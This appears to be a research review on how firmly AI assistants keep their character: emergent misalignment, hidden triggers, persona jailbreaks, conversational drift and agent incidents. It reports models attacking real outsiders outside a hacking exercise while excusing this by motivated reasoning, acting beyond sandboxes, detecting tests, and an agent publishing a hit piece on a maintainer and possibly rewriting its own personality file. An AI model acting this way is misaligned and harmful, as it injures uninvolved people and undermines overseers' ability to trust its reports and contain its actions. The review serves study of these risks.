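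A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked at the features that had become less active. Many related to answering questions or giving practical advice. The feature with the largest drop was most active at the marker that opens every assistant reply, and the passages that activated it were similar in tone to ChatGPT's usual replies. Restoring this "assistant persona" feature reduced misalignment to below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models, without making them incoherent.

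Turning down many of the features that could restore good behaviour made the original model misaligned only to a limited extent. OpenAI therefore describes the assistant features as protective and the toxic ones as driving the bad behaviour. If so, weakening the usual character does not produce a malicious one unless some other character also becomes active.

### How quickly does normal behaviour return?

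Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 answers containing insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 training steps, about 120 examples by their count, misalignment had fallen to 0.1 per cent. When they instead used correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, misalignment fell to 0.5 per cent after the same number of steps.

This suggests that the helpful character was still easy to recover. But after 180 steps, some other bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels. The model retrained on health advice had recovered its general manner, but it was still more likely than the one retrained on secure code to write insecure code, the habit that had caused the problem.

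The speed may be partly an artefact. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports experiments in which a few good examples also seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once. A difference in length between the good and bad training answers explained most of the effect. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. This is a reason not to rely on Wang and colleagues' figure of 120, although their result may have had a different cause.

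Dubiński and colleagues raise a more serious doubt, about whether the models had recovered at all. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the original test questions both with no system prompt and with one telling the model to write its answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure examples.

| Share of insecure code in training | Model | Misaligned answers, no system prompt | Misaligned answers, Python format |
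|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

When ordinary conversation made up even a tenth of the training data, the models seemed aligned in the standard test. They still misbehaved, but only in response to a cue that would mean nothing to most users. Similarly, models later trained on 10,000 good conversations could pass the standard test and still give misaligned answers to questions that contained hints of code.

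In another experiment, where the cue was a topic, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, but none when they said they were bored on a road trip.

When a model quickly returns to normal answers, its old character may have replaced the new one everywhere, or the model may have learned when to use each. Ordinary test questions can't distinguish between these possibilities. A developer who uses further training to correct a sudden personality change has the same problem. Restoring the model's earlier weights avoids it.

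### How general is the effect?

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. The models usually learned their assigned task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the problem and kept over 90 per cent of task performance.

That result is in tension with earlier work by Turner and colleagues (2025), which Wang and colleagues summarise. In a model with 14 billion weights, Turner and colleagues produced misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time, while 99 per cent of answers remained coherent. They were looking for conditions that made the effect strong, whereas the later study examined how consistently it appears, so both results may be right. Together, the results rule out the claim that any narrow bad training corrupts any model.

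The measured rates are also less reliable than they look. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that most studies reuse a small set of questions, and that the rates depend on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. A damaged model can also look like a malicious one. The researchers tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight open models trained on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

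Training on realistic mistakes seems less dangerous than training on manufactured ones. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on faulty code and wrong answers written by people. Once they excluded models that had become noticeably incoherent, less than 1 per cent of answers were misaligned. Synthetic data may have a stronger effect partly because it is uniformly bad, whereas an honest person gets only some things wrong.

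Follow-up studies in 2026 have mostly used models well behind the current leaders, partly because developers restrict access. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, which it describes as the largest leading model that outsiders could fine-tune through OpenAI's public service. Testing whether the newest commercial models are equally susceptible therefore falls mainly to their developers.

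In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, published by OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios. The models behaved better on dozens of benchmarks, including in fields the training didn't cover, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This encouraging result suggests that good traits generalise too, as the persona selection model would predict.

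### Bound together or easily displaced?

One can read emergent misalignment as evidence that a chatbot has a coherent character. If a change in its coding habits also changes its medical advice and its view of Nazis, these traits cannot be independent of each other. Another reading is that the default character is weak, since a few thousand training examples on another subject were enough to displace it.

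Both can be true, because they concern different quantities. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model answers either as its usual Assistant or as a malicious character. Let q be the probability that the malicious one answers. On some topic that the fine-tuning did not cover, let m be the share of harmful answers the malicious character gives and a the share the usual Assistant gives. If fine-tuning raises q by Δq, then

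change in harmful answers = Δq × (m − a).

As a hypothetical example, if q rises by 0.4 and the malicious character gives harmful answers half the time while the Assistant never does, harmful answers rise by 20 percentage points. The first factor, the rise in q, measures how easily training displaces the default character. The second, the difference between the two characters' rates of harmful answers, measures how closely traits go together, such as writing insecure code and behaving badly on other topics. Emergent misalignment requires both, because if either factor were zero, the narrow training would have no broad effect.

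The evidence suggests that a model's character traits are linked, but only loosely. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more crimes without making it less accurate, while steering it with a sarcasm feature did reduce its accuracy. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about control and invading privacy, and models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Traits seem to come in several overlapping groups, and a dataset can activate some groups more than others.

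It is harder to settle how easily the default gives way. The researchers used thousands of examples, nearly all bad in the same way, which is much more than a stray remark or one line in a prompt, and many models learned the task before their behaviour elsewhere changed. But 6,000 examples on a narrow subject are few for a model that had already been through full commercial post-training. Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o became misaligned to much the same degree whether or not it had been trained to refuse harmful requests, although this safety training did offer some protection when the researchers used reinforcement learning on o3-mini.

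Narrow training does not fully erase the starting character. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varied across questions. A model's internal activations on a question before the narrow training could be used to predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards, so the new behaviour depended partly on what the network already contained.

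The results on hidden triggers show that q also depends on the context. For a model trained on the fish recipes, q may be almost zero when the question is about a road trip and well above zero when it is about a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues call these context-dependent characters "conditional personas". Such a model has no single level of consolidation, and an average over many questions would hide the contexts in which its usual character changes.

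### Has it happened in a deployed chatbot?

No published explanation of the Sydney, Grok or GPT-4o episodes shows that they were cases of emergent misalignment. To show that, researchers would need to identify the narrow training responsible, compare the model before and after it without special prompting, and check that similar but harmless training did not have the same effect.

Grok's praise of Hitler looks most like the laboratory results, but xAI traced it to restored instructions, and whether earlier training contributed is a guess. Sydney's fine-tuning data remain unknown. The GPT-4o update rewarded the model for users' approval and produced flattery. Flattery is close to the behavior being rewarded, so its spread across many subjects can be explained without a hidden malicious character. The goblins, which were harmless, are the best-documented case of a trait spreading beyond the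 training meant for it.

The closest thing to a harmful case from a developer's real training involved a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, including dangerous ones, and kept for internal evaluations. Wang and colleagues found that it sometimes recommended suicide to people who had asked harmless questions about a problem in their lives. They think this was probably an unintended generalisation from that training. The model misbehaved in only a few areas, and further training on harmless human-written data made the misbehaviour up to three times as common in those areas without spreading it to others.

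Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting as a precaution while training its production models. They also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that a model still misbehaved in some contexts after further training on human feedback.

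## What do controlled tests show about how firmly the assistant character holds?

In a laboratory, researchers choose the intervention, so they know what changed and can run the same model without it. If they have the weights, they can also measure a shift inside the network and compare it with the model's answers. The drawback is that most models with public weights are smaller than the leading commercial chatbots.

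### Locating the assistant among other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester, a ghost and a hive mind. The models were Google's Gemma 2 (27 billion weights), Alibaba's Qwen 3 (32 billion) and Meta's Llama 3.3 (70 billion). Each character had five system prompts, and the researchers asked the same 240 questions under each, for 1,200 answers per character. They also asked each model the same questions in its ordinary role. Another model judged whether the answers were in character, and the researchers discarded those that were not.

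They then averaged the network's activations over each character's answers, so that a single list of numbers, or vector, represented each character. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

axis = average for the ordinary assistant − average for the role-played characters.

A reply is high on this axis if its activations resemble the ordinary assistant's, and low if they resemble the other characters'.

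A line can be drawn between any two averages, so the researchers checked whether this one reflected a real distinction within the network. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The main direction of variation among the characters ran from bards and ghosts at one end to evaluators and consultants at the other, and it was nearly the same in all three models. The ordinary assistant lay 3 per cent of the way in from the evaluators' end, but somewhere in the middle on each of the next nine directions. Characters in these models therefore seem to differ mainly in how closely they resemble the assistant.

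Steering showed that the axis also affects behaviour. When a system prompt told Qwen to be a debugger and someone asked its name, it still said it was Qwen, a language model. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Pushing further often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

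A prompt alone was usually enough to make these three assistants abandon an important value and give harmful answers. The researchers tested the models on 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a jailbreak that assigned a persona likely to answer it. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent of them, compared with between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent without the jailbreak. The jailbreaks came from a collection designed to defeat models' refusals, so ordinary role-play requests would presumably have much less effect. Steering the models towards the assistant end made harmful answers significantly less common.

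### Which conversations cause drift?

To study drift without jailbreaks, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the users. Each conversation involved help with code, help with writing, emotional support or a philosophical discussion about AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, each up to 15 turns long, and gave the tested models no system prompt.

The models stayed within the assistant's usual range during the coding and writing conversations, but moved steadily towards the other end of the axis during the emotional and philosophical ones. All three models did this, whichever AI played the user. The paper plots the movement but doesn't give a single figure for its size, and the axis has no everyday unit.

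In these experiments, how far the models drifted from the assistant character depended more on the subject of the conversation than on its length, which Microsoft had blamed for Sydney's behaviour. The models tended to drift when users pressed them to reflect on their own workings, asked what their experience was like, wanted writing in a distinctive voice or confided something painful. Technical questions, edits and practical requests kept them close to the assistant character.

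The content of the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. Earlier turns can still matter indirectly, because someone who has talked about grief for ten turns will write a different next message from someone who has just started.

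This suggests that drift can be reversed within a conversation, as happened in one of the paper's case studies. A jailbreak told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and Qwen gave unethical advice. When the user switched to ordinary requests for explanations, Qwen's activations gradually returned to the assistant's range. The next harmful request was about a fake passport, and Qwen refused it in half of the repeated trials, though it had complied consistently before. Thompson had noticed something similar when an ordinary search turned Sydney back into Bing.

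To test how a model's position on the axis relates to its behaviour, the researchers opened conversations with 2,750 combinations of a role and an unrelated question, then asked 440 harmful questions after each. The further a model's first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model answered the harmful questions, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Position therefore accounted for only 15 to 27 per cent of the variation, and most of it had other causes, including the role itself. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Models very rarely gave harmful answers after a first reply close to the assistant end.

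Some individual conversations were more worrying than these correlations suggest. In one long exchange about AI consciousness, Qwen hedged carefully at first but later told a user whose family was worried, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama came to endorse a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, though nobody had instructed either model to change character.

Lu and colleagues describe a model's position on the axis as "somewhat fragile". They also propose activation capping, which stops a model's activations from falling below a set point on the axis. Capping cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without reducing performance on four benchmarks.

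"Somewhat" is fair, since the models kept their usual character throughout conversations about code and could return to it after leaving. It is less clear how far the result applies to commercial chatbots. None of the three models was a leading one, and none reasoned before answering, whereas many commercial models now do. Real chatbots usually have a system prompt, and real users may not write as the simulated ones did.

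### Do prompts and training shift the same thing?

The Assistant Axis measures how assistant-like a reply is overall. Chen and colleagues had already developed a similar method for single traits, such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, in *Persona Vectors* (2025). *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how that method works.

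1. Write one prompt that calls for the trait and another that calls for its opposite, and have the model answer the same questions under both.
2. Have another model score the answers, and keep only those that are coherent and show the intended behaviour.
3. Average the activations over each set of answers, at one layer of the network.
4. Subtract one average from the other. The result is the persona vector, v = h⁺ − h⁻, where h⁺ is the average with the trait and h⁻ the average without it.

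Steering with the vector v can strengthen or weaken the trait. According to Marks and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that system prompts, examples in the conversation and training data can all shift a model along these directions. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) adds that the vectors could predict the personality changes caused by the kind of narrow fine-tuning that produces emergent misalignment.

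In simplified form, a model's level of some trait is then

trait = default + p + t,

where p is the shift due to the prompt and t the shift due to further training. Someone who measured only the total could not tell whether the prompt or the training was responsible. The equation also shows how a prompt can compensate for a change in the weights. OpenAI's emergency prompt for GPT-4o was an attempt to make p negative when t had become too large. None of these studies measured such directions inside Grok or the April version of GPT-4o, so applying the equation to them is an analogy.

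Marks and colleagues take the shared directions as support for the persona selection model, since prompting and training both seem to select among characters the network already represents. But a swing caused by a prompt is not equivalent to one caused by training. Deleting the prompt removes the shift it caused but leaves any shift caused by training. Training can also do more than add a constant amount of a trait. In the model trained on poisonous fish recipes, for example, the amount added depended on the subject of the conversation. And two changes that both increase sycophancy may differ in ways the sycophancy vector does not measure.

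Moskvoretskii and colleagues asked when these directions form. They extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from OLMo-3-7B, a model with 7 billion weights whose developers have released copies from throughout its training. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pre-training, although humour took much longer to develop than evil. The early vectors pointed in a rather different direction from the final ones but could still steer the fully post-trained assistant. Results were similar for a second model, with 8 billion weights.

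Post-training made evil and sycophantic answers less likely but did not remove the directions in the network's activations that produce them. Most of the reduction came during preference training. However, steering changes the activations directly, which users of a commercial chatbot cannot do, so the fact that these directions remain does not show that a conversation could easily activate them.

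### Can a trained character resist contrary prompts?

Characters that exist only in a system prompt tend to fade. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Llama 2 (70 billion weights) drifted significantly from its assigned persona within eight rounds of talking to itself. As Lu and colleagues summarise it, the study's explanation is that the model attends less to the system prompt as the conversation grows.

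In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether training makes a character hold more firmly. They gave 11 personas to each of three small, already post-trained assistants: Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 billion). The personas included a sarcastic one, a poetic one, a loving one and a saboteur that gave secretly harmful advice.

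For each persona, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements, such as one about being willing to tease people gently. A larger model used the statements to answer a set of questions in character, while the small model answered the same questions as it normally would. The researchers then trained the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. After that, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those too.

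To test the result, they gave the models 500 new questions and added one of eight instructions meant to break the character. One instruction was to ignore any role-play and respond in a way "that feels true to your real identity." They then used a separate classifier to identify the persona from the answer. Models given their persona through a system prompt frequently went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering worked much better than prompting for Llama and Gemma but poorly for Qwen. On average, the trained characters were the easiest to recognise.

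In another test, the original model answered a question in its usual style, and the trained model had to continue after the user wrote "Tell me more." That answer put pressure on the trained model to carry on as the original assistant. The scores below measure how well the classifier recognised the trained persona in the continuation, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Trained only on the larger model's answers | Also trained on its own reflections and conversations |
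|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

How a developer trains a character therefore affects how firmly it holds. The extra training also made the answers more coherent. A judging model chose them over the partly trained models' answers in 75 to 88 per cent of comparisons.

Maiya and colleagues also tested which of two traits the models favoured when given a choice. Training encouraged the traits in the written statements and suppressed opposite traits that the statements had not mentioned. It also made the characters of the three models, which came from different companies, much more alike. The correlation between their rankings of about 150 traits rose from a moderate 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards.

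The trained personas were harder to dislodge than prompted ones, but each had replaced an assistant character that a developer had already trained. The same method produced both the saboteur and the loving persona. These results fit the view that characters are stable but retrainable, and suggest that the stability comes more from the training method than from anything special about a helpful assistant.

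The contrary prompts were also fairly mild. Telling a sarcastic model to be itself is a good test of whether sarcasm has become its default, because a model that was only acting should stop. It is a weaker test of obedience, because the prompt does not name another character to adopt. Grok's restored instructions specified particular behaviour, and this experiment does not show whether a character trained in this way would have resisted them. The models were also very small by commercial standards. Large developers train for character but do not disclose the full details, so their chatbots could be more or less firmly trained than these.

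### What remains of the assistant when a model plays a part?

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a character that an assistant plays on request replaces the assistant or leaves it in place underneath. The study compared activations in the 4-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 when it answered as itself, played a part assigned by the system prompt, and wrote a story about a character. The parts were a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy.

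The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, the tool OpenAI had used to find the toxic persona in GPT-4o, to identify features connected with the assistant. One feature made the model validate the user's emotions. It was active in at least 99.5 per cent of samples, whether the model answered as itself or played any of the four parts, including the dog. Features for the assistant's habits and identity were almost entirely inactive when the model wrote stories, apart from one that appears early in the network's processing.

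The researchers conclude that an assigned persona keeps a core of the assistant and adds an immersive style and some content of its own. A character in a story lacks that core. This is some evidence that a chatbot can remain the same character when it plays an assigned part. But none of the four parts required Gemma to act against its values, and the persona jailbreaks used by Lu and colleagues show that a more hostile part can override refusals.

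Danilov and colleagues also found features that were active when the model was immersed in a role or story and usually inactive when it answered as itself. One was active in 4.3 per cent of ordinary assistant samples, but in 23 per cent of samples where the user expressed stress and 16.2 per cent where the user expressed anger. In such cases the assistant sometimes became theatrical and added stage directions, although nobody had asked it to act. Suppressing the features restored its normal manner.

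This agrees with the drift Lu and colleagues saw with vulnerable users, and suggests that emotional language can work as an unintended request for role play. The timing depended on the model. Gemma switched as soon as it received an emotional message, whereas Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, drifted over several turns. Since these two small models differed so much, a large commercial one may not follow either pattern.

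### Claude and the coin flip

Marks and colleagues tested whether the assistant's character would appear where it had no obvious reason to. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, an unfinished message in which a user proposes to flip a coin. The assistant will calculate the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice if the coin lands heads, and write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the user announces the result, and the model has to supply the next word.

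Claude wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The researchers repeated the test with 50 variants, pairing five tasks that Claude likes with five that it dislikes and swapping which side of the coin led to which. Claude consistently gave a higher probability to the result that led to the preferred task. The base model that Anthropic trained Claude from typically gave each side around 50 per cent, as expected for a fair coin.

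Post-training had taught the model to write the assistant's lines, but this line was the user's. Pure text prediction would give no reason to favour heads. The result is evidence of consolidation, because preferences associated with the assistant had spread to text in someone else's voice. Similarly, when the researchers gave Claude the opening of a document on making anthrax, with no dialogue around it, the model changed the subject every time.

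Marks and colleagues offer several explanations without choosing between them. The network itself may have taken on the assistant's preferences. It may have learned to predict that events generally turn out as the assistant would like. Or the assistant's traits may carry over to every character the network writes, including the user. In the published example, the unwanted task is also dangerous, so a general aversion to harmful text might explain part of the effect.

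The assistant character does not appear in every context. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as though the request were part of a computer file, as a base model might, instead of writing the poem. The coin-flip test shows how widely the assistant's preferences appear, but it put no pressure on the character. A preference can appear in many contexts and still change when someone argues against it.

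### Commercial models after long coding sessions

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on long sessions with commercial models. The researchers collected 57 real sessions in which people had worked with AI coding tools, some thousands of steps long. They copied a session at different points, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not influence the session itself. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length.

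A judging model scored each answer from 0 to 3 according to how closely it matched the cautious manner of a standard assistant. The drift gap is

gap = score after filler − score after the real session,

so a positive gap means that the real session had moved the model away from that manner. In the main comparison, 23 models from 10 organisations each received text from the same long session. For 17 of them, the gap was at least 0.30. Among models from one company, Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83, while that of Claude Opus 4.1 was close to zero.

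The shift was usually present at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily afterwards, unlike the accumulating drift that people suspected in Sydney's long sessions. On average, the gap hardly changed when the coding tool condensed the conversation to save space. Text from an unrelated session had a similar effect to the model's own, so the shift seems to have depended on working material in general rather than a particular history with one user.

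The size of the effect is uncertain. When the researchers extended the test to all 57 sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap was only 0.165, and judging models from five companies disagreed on whether it was positive. The judges agreed better on which models drifted more. Answers to questions about the model's identity scored nearly perfectly throughout, so the models had become more willing to state opinions but still identified themselves correctly.

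Whether this should count as losing the assistant character is debatable. The scoring treats "I don't have preferences" as the proper answer and "Python" as drift, but a developer might be happy for its chatbot to have a favourite language. Ding and colleagues say they measured a change in observable manner and did not assume that any underlying persona had changed.

Inserting a short reminder could reverse the change, and most models then scored close to the maximum. However, the reminder stated that the model had no aesthetic preferences, and some of the questions that followed asked about its preferences, so a high score may only show that the model followed the latest instruction.

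These results apply more directly to commercial systems than results from small open models do, but every model in the main comparison continued a session that Claude had produced. Models from other companies may have been picking up Claude's style from the text, and the researchers did not test how all 23 models would drift in their own sessions. Newer models also vary widely. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, the largest among the new models, while GPT-6 had almost none and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

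## Does a character that is stable in conversation also govern what the model does as an agent?

Most tests of an assistant's character, even those that use long coding sessions, measure how the model answers questions. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, so its actions matter more than its answers. Lu and colleagues found that technical conversations keep models close to the assistant character. Agents mostly do technical work, so they might stay close to it too.

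But agents work under different conditions from chatbots in conversation. They may run for hours without hearing from anyone, so most of the text they continue from is their own. When that text becomes too long, the software has the model summarise it and continue from the summary, which is called compaction. Any mistake in the summary becomes part of the agent's record of what happened. Some agents also have a personality file that the operator writes and the agent may be able to edit.

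### Replaying the July incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Mythos 5 went outside the exercise and attempted a supply-chain attack, an attack that puts malicious code into software other people install. It targeted the maintainer of an open-source project, a real person with no connection to the exercise. In its reasoning, the model called its targets "personas", as though the evaluators had invented them.

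In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether Mythos 5 had mistaken a real person for a fictional one, which would make the incident weak evidence about its values. They replayed the situation after compacting the transcript into a summary at the point where the model was about to submit its malicious change. They replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "persona", with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications that stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the model was on the real internet.

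The researchers let the model resume the task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator made up the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Further clarifications made these correct answers more common but did not change how often it attacked. With all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Also adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25.

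"Continued" is a broad category that includes preparing an attack as well as attempting one. The model started each run partway through a plan, and the clarifications came in a summary rather than in the instructions, where a user would normally set the scope. In one published excerpt, the model noticed that its summary contradicted itself, so it may have had some reason to doubt it. None of this explains why the clarifications changed the model's answers but not its actions.

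Five other models also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people: Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

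### A sincere mistake or an excuse?

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for saying that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but many human developers have such a file because they use Claude to write code. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the attack go ahead. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they lacked the information about training needed to check.

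Anthropic found a similar pattern in a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during an exercise. The company showed copies of the model each result from that session on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the session, the model had clearly made that judgement in its reasoning for about 1 per cent of its actions.

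Anthropic also replayed the moment just before the model committed to the upload. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it was or might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. The model still acted outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in about 45 per cent of runs with or without that evidence. Only an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 per cent of runs.

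One line worked here when AISI's 16 clarifications did not, possibly because of timing. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time if it had taken three turns since. AISI's clarifications were in a summary that moved further back in the context as the model worked. The two teams also counted different actions, so the results are not strictly comparable.

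The model's answers changed during the task too. Soon after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in as many as 88 per cent of its answers to Anthropic's questions. By the time it published the package, the figure had fallen close to zero. It then rose to about 40 per cent after a compaction, which suggests that the accumulated text had been shaping its answers. AISI saw a similar trend when it questioned the model after every turn. Asking an agent midway through a task whether it is doing harm is therefore an unreliable check.

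Mythos 5 changed its account of the facts, which determined whether its stated principle applied, but it did not start saying that attacking strangers was acceptable. Anthropic first reported that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, but later said this claim was too strong. Its analysis of the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not express.

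### What the gap means for character

Neither investigation reports that Mythos 5 took a new name, turned hostile or described itself differently, although neither measured its persona directly. Anthropic says the models in its own incidents never stopped trying to solve the exercise they had been given. Someone who only discussed the case with Mythos 5 might have found a conventional assistant that disapproved of attacking strangers. A steady conversational manner is incomplete evidence of a consolidated character, because a model's conduct can stop matching its values while its manner stays the same.

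The model's behaviour was stable, however, since sixteen clarifications changed its answers but not what it did. Minder and colleagues define a persona by how it responds to different situations. By that definition, a single stable character could condemn an attack when asked and carry one out when absorbed in a task. People also sometimes act against what they say. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training, which is meant to give it good values, may have generalised better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. That would resemble the conditional personas that narrow fine-tuning produced in GPT-4o, with work on a task as the cue that triggers the persona.

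The drive to finish the task may instead come from outside the Assistant persona. Marks and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as it has in programs that learned chess without human examples. They expect that much larger post-training would give such behaviour more opportunity to develop in language models, though they had not found their persona model any less useful after post-training grew in 2025. Finding excuses to carry on is very human, which fits the persona explanation, but training that rewarded only finished tasks might produce the same excuses, and the replays don't show which explanation is correct.

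To see how widespread the behaviour was, AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. It also read the models' reasoning to find out why they had not tried to in the other runs.

| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason given for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
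| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 behaved well every time here, but mostly because it expected the attack to be too difficult. If the model might have acted differently with an easier target, its good conduct is no better proof of settled values than good answers in conversation.

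These figures are hard to interpret because some models may have recognised that they were in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have behaved differently than it would on the real internet. Mythos 5 rarely suspected that its alignment was being tested. The newer Claude models suspected this much more often, so their low rates might reflect better values or better detection of tests. In Anthropic's simulated version of its own incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

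All of this evidence comes from hacking exercises in which the evaluators had switched off the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. According to The Record, AISI said its evaluation design had "to some degree" enabled the July incident. The findings may not apply to an agent booking travel or tidying a spreadsheet.

### An agent with a personality file

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026).

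The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its own through a computer and online accounts. OpenClaw stores the agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md, which the model reads at the start of each session. The operator later came forward anonymously and supplied the file, which *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) printed in full. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and encouraged it to have strong opinions, swear, "call things out" and support free speech. Under the heading "Don't stand down", the file told the agent not to let humans or other AIs intimidate it.

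These lines partly explain the post. An agent that follows them might well treat a rejection as bullying and answer it in public, and the operator had also told it to blog frequently about its work. But nothing in the file told it to research a volunteer's background or try to damage his reputation. The agent also broke the file's "only real rule", which began "Don't be an asshole". Like Grok under its restored instructions, the agent went further than the combative manner it had been told to adopt.

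The file may have changed over time. It ended with an invitation for the agent to update it, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared. If the agent wrote them, it had changed its own character by editing the file, and each later session began from the altered version. This was a more ordinary case of a prompt with bad effects if the operator wrote them. Shambaugh thought the answer was probably somewhere between the two.

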